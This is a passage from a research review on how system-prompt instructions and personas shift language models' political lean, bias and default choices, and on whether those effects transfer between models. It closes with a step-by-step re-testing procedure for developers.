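Two other results are harder to reconcile. In the earlier paper, after Tam removed the partisan component, the chat model wrote that Medicare for All would be a step back for patient care. In the later paper, the unaltered model gave a neutral description. The prompts may have been in different formats. A chat model given an unfinished sentence without the chat template may continue it much as a base model would. Running the unaltered model with and without the template would show whether its neutrality depends partly on the template.

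The claim that chat models are neutral only on the surface has two parts. The first, that partisan information survives chat training, has reasonable support in this one model. The second, that ordinary use can easily bring partisan text back, is a conjecture. Tam suggests this could happen if a model infers the user's party over a conversation. The idea is plausible because Törnberg and Schimmel found that a single sentence about the user's politics shifted the responses of six chat models. It also fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that chat training usually makes models more suggestible. Neither study shows that the activations Tam identified are responsible.

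### Neutral when possible, left when forced?

Tam also challenges the finding that chat models lean left, arguing that it may result from questionnaires that don't let a model present both sides.

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, let models choose neutrality. They showed models posts by politicians and asked for one of four responses: support, oppose, neutral or not sure. In all three pairs, the chat version gave more neutral answers than the base version:

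| Model | Neutral, base version | Neutral, chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

The prompts included a neutral option but did not instruct the models to choose it, so these differences reflect how much the models hedge by default, not how they respond to an instruction. The chat models gave more neutral answers, so an instruction to take a side could change more of their answers.

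Osman and colleagues asked about each post using five different wordings. Answers from Gemma's chat version agreed across wordings less often than those from its base version (49.5% compared with 60.8%), but excluding neutral and unsure answers made the two rates almost equal. So chat training seems to have made Gemma give neutral or unsure answers to some wordings without making it switch sides more often.

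These results support Tam's point that chat models hedge when they can. But most of the models in Osman and colleagues' wider comparison still favored posts by Democrats over posts by Republicans, even though they could have answered "neutral". Rozado also found a left lean using free-text measures, so forced choice can't fully explain the lean.

The tasks differ in how much they require a model to take a position. A model can finish "Medicare for All would" by describing the policy, but it can't write a policy recommendation without recommending something. A chat model might therefore be neutral in the first task and left-leaning in the second, so an instruction to be neutral would change little in the first and push against the model's lean in the second.

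### An instruction that overshot

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest experiment on how the amount of chat training changes an instruction's effect. The models are old, but the researchers tested the same model repeatedly during training, which few outsiders can do. They used *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which rewards a model for the kinds of replies people prefer. The least-trained version had already completed 50 steps of this training, so it was not a pure base model.

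In one test, a law professor asks the model whether to admit a student to a class and gives the student's race, sex, grades and test score. The researchers changed only the race and measured discrimination as the probability of a "yes" for Black students minus the probability for white students. Zero means equal treatment, and a negative number means discrimination against Black students. Some prompts added an instruction to make fair recommendations that were in no way based on race or gender. Others also had the model reason about fairness before it answered.

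These are approximate scores, in percentage points, for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. Where the paper's text gives only the direction, the table does too.

| Training steps | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −15 | −15 | −5 |
| 200 | Negative | Negative | 0 |
| 600 | Negative | 0 | Positive |
| 800 | −3 | Positive | +7 |
| 1,000 | Negative | +10 | Positive |

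After 50 steps, the plain instruction had almost no effect. It produced equal treatment after about 600 steps, and by 1,000 steps the model favored Black students over white students by 10 points. With reasoning, the model treated both groups equally after about 200 steps and then also began to favor Black students.

The final score changed sign, but the shift did not. The instruction never made the model treat Black students worse than it did by default, so there was no crossover. In the formula b + k(t − b), with a target t of zero, the plain instruction's compliance k was about 0 after 50 steps and 1 after 600, and exceeded 1 after that.

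The results with reasoning fit a fixed push better than a target. The instruction with reasoning raised the score by 10 points both times, from −15 to −5 after 50 training steps and from −3 to +7 after 800. The same push fell short of zero when the default gap was large and overshot it when training had made the gap small. With the plain instruction, the push also grew during training, from about zero to more than 10 points.

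Equal treatment may be hard to achieve in this test because the model is given only one student at a time and can't compare its answers about different students. The stereotype questions in the same study offer a safer option, "can't be determined," which is correct whenever the question gives too little information. On these questions, more training kept reducing bias, and the instruction worked best in the most heavily trained version.

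The overshoot is also an example of meaning 3, in which an instruction improves one model's answers and worsens another's. After 50 training steps, the instruction with reasoning reduced the gap between the groups from 15 points to 5. After 800 steps, it increased the gap from 3 points to 7. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on whether favoring a historically disadvantaged group is wrong, which they say depends on context and local law. If the goal is equal treatment, though, the instruction improved the model's answers early in training but made them worse later.

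Each test used one main wording, and the researchers did not systematically vary it. The crossing points of 200 and 600 steps come from one training run, so they are weak evidence of how much training another model would need.

Current chat models may favor disadvantaged groups even before they are told not to discriminate. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites research in which chat models favored Black and female job applicants, while base models showed much weaker effects. Telling a chat model with this preference not to discriminate by race would help separate the two explanations. If the instruction sets equality as a target, the model's preference for Black applicants should shrink, which would be the opposite of the 2023 model's shift. If the instruction acts as a fixed push toward a disadvantaged group, the preference should grow.

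### A threshold of size or of training?

Ganguli and colleagues concluded that models with at least about 22 billion parameters can correct their biases when asked. This threshold may exist partly because smaller models had little bias for an instruction to correct. In the stereotype test, smaller models had bias scores near zero by default, and in the admissions test, models below 52 billion parameters treated Black and white students almost equally.

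A test of gender stereotypes gives better evidence. Models filled in a pronoun in sentences about occupations, and the test measured the correlation between their use of female pronouns and the share of women in each job. By default the correlation was about 0.6 at every model size, so even small models showed a bias that an instruction could reduce. An instruction to avoid stereotyping lowered the correlation only in models with at least 22 billion parameters.

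Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, put the threshold at 3.8 billion parameters. They used the pronoun sentences and some of the stereotype questions, but not the admissions test. Microsoft's Phi-3, which is that size, became fairer when told to avoid bias, and so did three larger Llama 2 models. An OLMo model with one billion parameters became less fair, and two small GPT-2 models could not produce answers in the required format.

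The models below this threshold, GPT-2 and the OLMo model, are base models, while Phi-3 is a chat model with extensive safety training. The threshold of 3.8 billion parameters may therefore separate base models from chat models instead of small models from large ones. Liu and colleagues attribute much of Phi-3's results to safety training. Testing the base and chat versions of a one-billion-parameter model would help separate the effects of size and training.

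They also tried the opposite instruction, telling models to make sure that their answers were biased and involved stereotyping. These are the changes from each model's default:

| Model | Gender and occupation | Religion | Physical appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | Fairer | Less fair | Less fair |
| Llama 2 7B | Less fair | Less fair | Less fair |
| Llama 2 13B | Less fair | Fairer | Fairer |
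| Llama 2 70B | Less fair | Less fair | Less fair |

The instruction had opposite effects on Phi-3 and Llama 2 13B on all three topics, backfiring in one of the two models each time. This pattern is consistent with a crossover, but establishing one would require standard errors and more than one wording of the instruction.

The scoring may partly explain these results. On the pronoun sentences, only an answer beginning with "they", "their" or "them" counted as fair, so a refusal would count as unfair. On the religion and appearance questions, "cannot be determined" was the fair answer, so a model that refused to follow the instruction could score well. That would explain Llama 2 13B's results but not Phi-3's, which show the opposite pattern.

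## Does a classification carry over from one model to another?

Suppose a developer finds that the instruction "argue from the economic left" amplifies one model's lean, and then switches to another model. The direction of the shift, its size and the label "amplifying" might each carry over or not.

For models that follow instructions, whether the sign or the label carries over depends on the form of the instruction. A directional instruction like this one moves them all the same way, so the sign carries over, but the label changes for a model that leans right by default. The target instruction "be politically neutral" opposes any lean from the midpoint, so the label carries over, but the sign depends on which way the model leans by default. The size can vary in both cases.

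Sakhawat reports a test of seven models on the Political Compass Test. Six scored between −2.5 and −6.3 on the economic axis, where negative numbers mean left, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored +3.0. A left-wing persona that amplifies the lean of the first six would oppose the lean of Grok 4.1 Fast, so its label would not carry over. Even a single model can be hard to label. Grok 4 scored −0.4 on the same questionnaire, just left of center, but slightly right of center on the economic axes of two other questionnaires.

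### Personas and the sign of the shift

The persona experiment by Bućan and colleagues gives good reason to expect the sign to carry over, at least for strongly worded political instructions. They calculated how much of the variance in scores (their spread around the overall average) is associated with the persona and how much with the model. The last column is the variance left after the other three.

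| Axis | Persona | Model | Interaction | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 88.2% | 2.5% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Society | 93.1% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 1.1% |

In this experiment, knowing the persona helps predict a score far more than knowing the model. But Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the persona's share is high partly because they wrote the personas to cover the whole political range. Mild personas would have produced a smaller share. The model's low share is more informative, since a model that refused to adopt the personas would have raised it.

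The interaction is the share of the variance that comes from models responding differently to the same persona. It is about three times as large as the share due to the model alone on the economic axis, and seven times as large on the society axis. It is also too large to be variation between repeated runs, which is counted in the remainder. So these models differ mostly in how they respond to personas, which a measurement of their defaults would miss.

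The interaction in this experiment is mainly a difference in how far the models moved, because every family of personas moved them in the intended direction. Average movement ranged from 24.0 points for DeepSeek to 33.3 for Kimi K2. How far a model moved on one axis was also a poor guide to how far it moved on another. Gemini moved third furthest on economic questions but was among the two that moved least on social questions. Across the seven models, the correlation between movement on the two axes was 0.54 (p = 0.21).

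Bućan and colleagues also calculated how far each persona shifted a model's answer to each of the 70 questions, then correlated these shifts between every pair of models. With the most extreme personas, the average correlation was 0.81 for the economic right, 0.79 for authoritarians, 0.73 for the economic left and 0.66 for libertarians. With the moderate personas, it was only 0.34 to 0.46.

The moderate personas might produce lower correlations between models because models interpret mild wording differently. But mild wording probably also causes smaller shifts, so random variation between runs makes up more of the measured shift. Splitting each model's ten runs in half and correlating the two halves could separate these explanations. If the halves agree closely, the low correlations reflect differences between the models.

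An extreme persona may also make models give similar answers, however they usually interpret the question, by pushing them all to "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". The best evidence for transfer comes from these extreme personas, but most people who write a system prompt want something closer to the moderate ones.

The direction in which a total score moves can carry over from one model to another even when the direction of individual answers does not. Under the extreme authoritarian persona, all seven models moved in the same direction on about three-quarters of the questions. On the other 17 or so, at least one model moved the other way or didn't move, yet every model's total moved toward authority. A developer who cares about one question, such as one about taxes, shouldn't rely on the total.

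### Why another audit attributes the variance to the model

Sakhawat found what looks like the opposite. The model accounted for more than 90% of the variance on nearly every axis, and the prompt for less than 2%.

The prompts differed much less, however. Sakhawat introduced each statement in ten ways, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition:" and "State your opinion on the following proposition:". None asked the model to take a side, so we would expect all ten to be nearly orthogonal to political position. Changing the introduction typically moved a model by a few tenths of a point on the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, which runs from −10 to +10.

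With invented scores, the same two models can produce both results:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Left-wing persona | Right-wing persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 61 | 90 | 10 |
| Model B | 70 | 71 | 94 | 14 |

The model accounts for 99% of the variance in the two wording columns, and the persona accounts for more than 99% in the two persona columns. A variance share depends on the prompts and models in an experiment, so neither study's figure measures how much models or prompts matter in general.

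Sakhawat's result doesn't depend on Grok's unusual position. Without Grok, the model still accounts for about 97% of the variance on the Political Compass Test's economic axis, as calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The exception to the 90% pattern is an authority axis, on which the model accounted for 73% of the variance and the prompt for 1%. The remaining quarter or so could be chance or a difference in how the models responded to particular wordings. The experiment can't separate the two because each model answered only once with each wording.

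*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found a similar pattern with 15 models and three versions of its prompts, from generic to specific. The typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between versions, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. But some models moved as many as seven places in the overall ranking, so a small effect of wording can change which of two similar models scores higher.

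### One suggestion in four wordings

The wording of a suggestion can have a much larger effect than the wording of a survey question. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, had seven models play a game in which four players share a resource. Each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens, and the tokens lose value as the group takes more. Some prompts included a pre-filled choice, such as "Your extraction this round: 26", followed by one of four sentences:

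- *Pre-selected*: the value is pre-selected, and the player can change it.
- *Pre-filled*: the value has been pre-filled, and the player may keep it or choose another.
- *Shown*: the value is shown by default, and the player should select whatever number they prefer.
- *Suggested*: the system suggests the value, and the player should choose their preferred number.

The paper calls the pre-filled number a "default", but it is part of the prompt and not the model's own habit. These are the probabilities that each model chose 26, a number that no sensible strategy for the game recommends:

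| Model | Pre-selected | Pre-filled | Shown | Suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.90 | 0.99 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

Montero-Porras and colleagues count a probability above 0.7 as following the suggestion and one below 0.5 as rejecting it. Three models rejected the number when it was described as "pre-selected" and followed it when it was described as "pre-filled", although the two wordings mean almost the same thing. Someone who tested Qwen with only one wording could have classified it as obedient or immune, depending on which one they used.

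Replacing the "pre-selected" sentence with the "shown" sentence also had opposite effects on different models, making Qwen and Gemma less likely to choose 26 but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano more likely to. The researchers read these probabilities directly from the models' output, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference. However, this compares two wordings, so it doesn't show that adding an instruction where there was none would push the models in opposite directions.

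Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that the wording matters more than the model, but their results support this for 18 and contradict it for 26. For 26, among the six models with complete results, the model accounts for about 63% of the variance in these probabilities, the wording for 16% and their interaction for 20%. For 18, the number a self-interested player would choose if everyone else did the same, the wording accounts for 64%, the model for 6% and the interaction for 29%. The interaction is large for both numbers, so how one model responds to a sentence is a poor basis for predicting how another model will.

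A second game weakens the conclusion further, because it shows that a classification can fail to carry over from one task to another even when the model and the sentence stay the same. Players in this game contributed tokens to a shared project, and GPT-5.4 and Gemma barely responded to the pre-filled number under any wording. With the "pre-selected" sentence, the number raised Llama's probability of choosing it by an average of 0.96 in this game and 0.35 in the first. For GPT-5.4, the average increases were 0.04 and 0.63.

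### Nonsense text and meaningful cues

*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence for transfer. The researchers gave five models pairs of contradictory requests, such as one to argue that remote work improves productivity and another to argue that it reduces it. With nothing else in the prompt, the models usually tried to do both. The researchers then put a short phrase before the second request, such as a claim to be the system administrator or a reminder of the user's patience. As a control, they put meaningless filler text (*lorem ipsum*) in the same place.

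The table shows the percentage of responses that followed only the second request minus the percentage that followed only the first. These differences are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Nothing added | Nonsense | Meaningful phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | −6.0 | −14.8 | +18.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | −3.0 | +29.1 | +51.1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | +1.0 | +23.7 | +41.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −19.0 | −14.1 | +19.8 |
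| Mistral 7B | +1.0 | −43.8 | −12.5 |

The nonsense moved the two Qwen models strongly toward the second request and Mistral 7B strongly toward the first. Geng and colleagues note that the Qwen models sometimes used the nonsense as a heading or label in their answers, so these models may have treated it as a sign that the second request was a separate section.

Compared with the nonsense, the meaningful phrases moved all five models 18 to 34 points toward the second request, which isolates the effect of their meaning. But a user would compare the phrase with no phrase at all, and by that measure Mistral 7B still moved 13.5 points away from the second request. This reversal is probably not due to chance, because the model's default was estimated from 100 responses, which gives a standard error of about 4 points if the responses are independent.

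The result here also depends on the choice of score. If we count the responses that followed only the second request, without subtracting those that followed only the first, both kinds of text raised the score in all five models. The added text made the models less likely to attempt both requests, so the percentage that followed only the first and the percentage that followed only the second could both rise.

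Geng and colleagues wrote 400 phrases and grouped them into 13 strategies, such as claiming authority, invoking urgency or appealing to a favor. The order of the strategies carried over between models much better than the size of their effects. The models largely agreed on which strategies worked best, with a *Kendall's W* of 0.84, where 0 means the rankings have nothing in common and 1 means they are identical. But the share of responses that followed only the second request ranged from 27% for Mistral 7B to 64% for Qwen3 235B.

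Phrases within the same strategy varied widely, but each strategy's score is an average over roughly 30 phrases, which cancels out many of the peculiarities of individual wordings. This may explain why these rankings agree so well when the sentences about pre-filled numbers had such different effects across models. Prompts with no relevant meaning have nothing comparable to carry over. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) searched for irrelevant prompts that improved one OLMo model's performance, but they generally worked poorly on other models and other tests.

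### Does the best prompt stay the best?

People who switch models also want to know whether the best prompt for the old model will be the best for the new one. Most research on this measures accuracy, so it concerns meaning 3 of "opposite directions", in which the same instruction improves one model's answers and worsens another's.

*Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) summarizes several early studies, from 2024, which found that prompt performance carried over poorly from one model to another. Sclar and colleagues found that the performance of different prompt formats was only weakly correlated between models. Cao and colleagues found little agreement between models' rankings of prompts, with a Kendall's W of 0.238, far below the 0.84 for persuasive strategies. Voronov and colleagues found that the best prompt template for one model was often not the best for another,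 even within a family. In the same year, Mizrahi and colleagues called for evaluating models with several prompts instead of one.

Later work has found similar disagreement. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested 58 prompt wordings on six models that estimated scores. The choice of model usually mattered more than the choice of prompt, and prompts that worked well on one model seldom worked well on another. The main exception was DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, with a correlation of 0.52.

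In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) added combinations drawn from 100 adjectives to the instructions for multiple-choice questions and estimated how much each adjective raised or lowered accuracy. The adjectives with the largest effects differed almost completely between model families. "Academic" was the most helpful word for OpenAI's o3 and the most harmful for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, while "active" and "plain" helped GPT-4o-mini and harmed o3.

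This reversal is doubtful. In a follow-up with the same kind of prompt but only five adjectives per model, "active" slightly helped o3 and hurt GPT-4o-mini, the opposite of the main result. The effects are also tiny. In the follow-up, for example, "academic" lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, or less than two of the 285 questions.

The rankings also aren't stable for a single model. When Malmqvist repeated the experiment on a different set of science questions, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.002 for Phi-3 and 0.019 for Llama 3 70B. If a model's ranking changes this much between tests, a difference between two models' rankings is weak evidence that the models themselves differ. Changing the instruction to "adopt the persona of" an expert with the given quality reversed the effect's sign in 9 of 25 cases. If the signs were random, 9 or fewer reversals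 would happen about 11% of the time.

Other researchers have used software to optimize a prompt for one model and then given it to another. The results are mixed:

- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged prompts among 11 models on a test of logical inference. Accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on average compared with the models' original prompts, and about 90% of the answers stayed the same.
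- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found gains in 31 of 49 pairings of a prompt with a model it wasn't optimized for, losses in 16 and no change in two. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.5% to 17.6%. The researchers tested the gains for significance but not the losses, so the 16 losses are weak evidence of harm.
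- *PMPO* (2025) reports that prompts optimized on large models often work poorly on small ones. On a navigation task, a prompt from Qwen2.5 32B gave a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model an accuracy of 58%, compared with 77% for a prompt optimized on the DeepSeek model itself. But the same Qwen prompt gave Llama 3.1 8B 86%, better than the 80% from Llama's own.
- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened the examples in prompts as far as one model allowed, then tried them on five others. The shortened prompts usually still worked. At the most predictable output setting, however, the one from Qwen2.5 32B failed on all five.

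The clearest examples of transfer between models involve a trait of the answers instead of their accuracy. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) searched for system prompts that made a small Qwen3 model's creative answers more varied. The ten resulting prompts, unchanged, also raised all six measures of diversity and novelty in two larger Qwen3 models. Prompts from Llama and Mistral models also increased the small Qwen model's diversity, but by only 64% to 67% as much as its own prompts did.

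Effects on traits may carry over between models better than effects on accuracy because trait prompts ask directly for what the researcher measures. Any model that understands a request for unusual ideas can try to supply them. A prompt that raises accuracy, however, may work by correcting a mistake that only some models make. Researchers could test this explanation by measuring how well both kinds of effect carry over, using the same prompts and models.

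### Deriving the label for each model

Whether an instruction is "amplifying" or "opposing" depends on the model's default, so a label from one model shouldn't simply be copied to another. It is better to record what the instruction is meant to do, such as "move left" or "reach the midpoint", and measure each model's default. That intended effect and the default together determine whether the instruction should amplify or oppose the model's lean.

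This example uses Bućan and colleagues' 0–100 economic scale, on which 100 is furthest left. Grok 4.3's default of 45.8 is from their experiment, and the second model is invented. The predictions use the earlier formula k(t − b), with a compliance k of 0.8.

| Instruction | Target | Grok 4.3, default 45.8 | Invented model, default 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue from the economic left | 100 | +43.4, opposing | +30.4, amplifying |
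| Argue from the economic right | 0 | −36.6, amplifying | −49.6, opposing |
| Be politically neutral | 50 | +3.4, opposing | −9.6, opposing |

For the first two instructions, the predicted signs match what Bućan and colleagues observed with their personas. Deriving the label from Grok's default gives the correct answer, whereas copying "amplifying" from GPT-5 would not. The neutrality prediction is less useful for Grok. A shift of 3.4 points might have nothing to do with neutrality, since a persona with no political content moved DeepSeek by 3.9 points.

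The method also made wrong predictions. In the 2025 study by Bernardelle and colleagues, the label "left leaning libertarian" should have moved all seven open models to the economic left, but three moved right. Measuring the models' defaults could not have revealed this, because the method assumes that a model moves in the requested direction. GPT-5.2 also violated this assumption when it moved against cues in the experiment by Blandfort and colleagues.

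Montero-Porras and colleagues used a version of this method in their games. They classified a pre-filled number as agreeing with a model if it was already the model's most likely choice, and as conflicting otherwise. In the resource game, the "pre-selected" sentence raised the probability of a conflicting number by 0.58 on average and that of an agreeing number by 0.25. The classification therefore helped predict the size of the shift, but perhaps only because an agreeing number starts with a higher probability and has less room to rise. Dividing each increase by the largest increase possible would show whether conflict has any further effect.

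### Saturation, overshoot and rewording

Even a correct derived label can lead to wrong predictions about a stronger version of the same instruction. "Opposing" correctly describes both the middle-strength and the radical economic-left personas, but the radical one moved Grok less far left. A developer who wanted a larger shift would therefore have got a smaller one by strengthening the wording.

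The label also doesn't show whether a model will overshoot, as Ganguli and colleagues found late in training. If "be politically neutral" moves the invented model from 62 to 35, the instruction has opposed the model's lean, as predicted, but left it 15 points from neutral instead of 12.

Rewording is harder to handle because an instruction's effect can change while its purpose stays the same. All four sentences in the resource game presented the number 18, but GPT-5.4's probability of choosing it ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. On a measure that also counts partial moves toward the number, the sentence inviting players to select whatever they preferred moved choices away from 18 on average. A label should therefore refer either to one exact wording or to an average over several wordings, and a report should make clear which.

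### Re-testing a new model

A developer who changes models can check an instruction with a small experiment. The steps below require about 800 answers per model for 100 questions.

1. *Fix the definitions first.* Write down the trait score, the reference point and the direction or target that the instruction is meant to produce. Choosing them after seeing the results makes it easy to find a reversal.
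2. *Measure the default twice.* Use questions from the intended task, with the same system prompt and settings that users will have. Keep one set of answers for the lean and the other for the baseline. If many scores are at the end of the scale, replace some questions.
3. *Add an irrelevant text.* Put a neutral passage of about the same length where the instruction will go. If it moves the score as much as the instruction does, the words of the instruction may not be responsible.
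4. *Test five wordings of the instruction.* Include the exact wording that the developer plans to use. If the wordings produce shifts of different signs, report them separately, because their average would hide the disagreement.
5. *Calculate the shift and its standard error.* Take the differences question by question. If they have a standard deviation of 60 words, 100 questions give a standard error of 6 words, so a shift of 5 words would be indistinguishable from zero.
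6. *Derive the label and check the result.* Compare the shift with the lean, and the final score with the target. If the two default measurements disagree about the lean, leave out the label and report only the shift.
7. *Run the old model on the same questions.* This separates a change in the default from a change in the response to the instruction. If the shifts have opposite signs, use the Gail–Simon test to check for a crossover.

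The procedure is worth repeating after a new release, an edit to the system prompt or a change in a setting such as verbosity. After a small update, a first check can cover just the default and the exact wording in use, which takes about 300 answers. If either the default or the shift has changed noticeably, the tests with other wordings and irrelevant text need to be repeated too.
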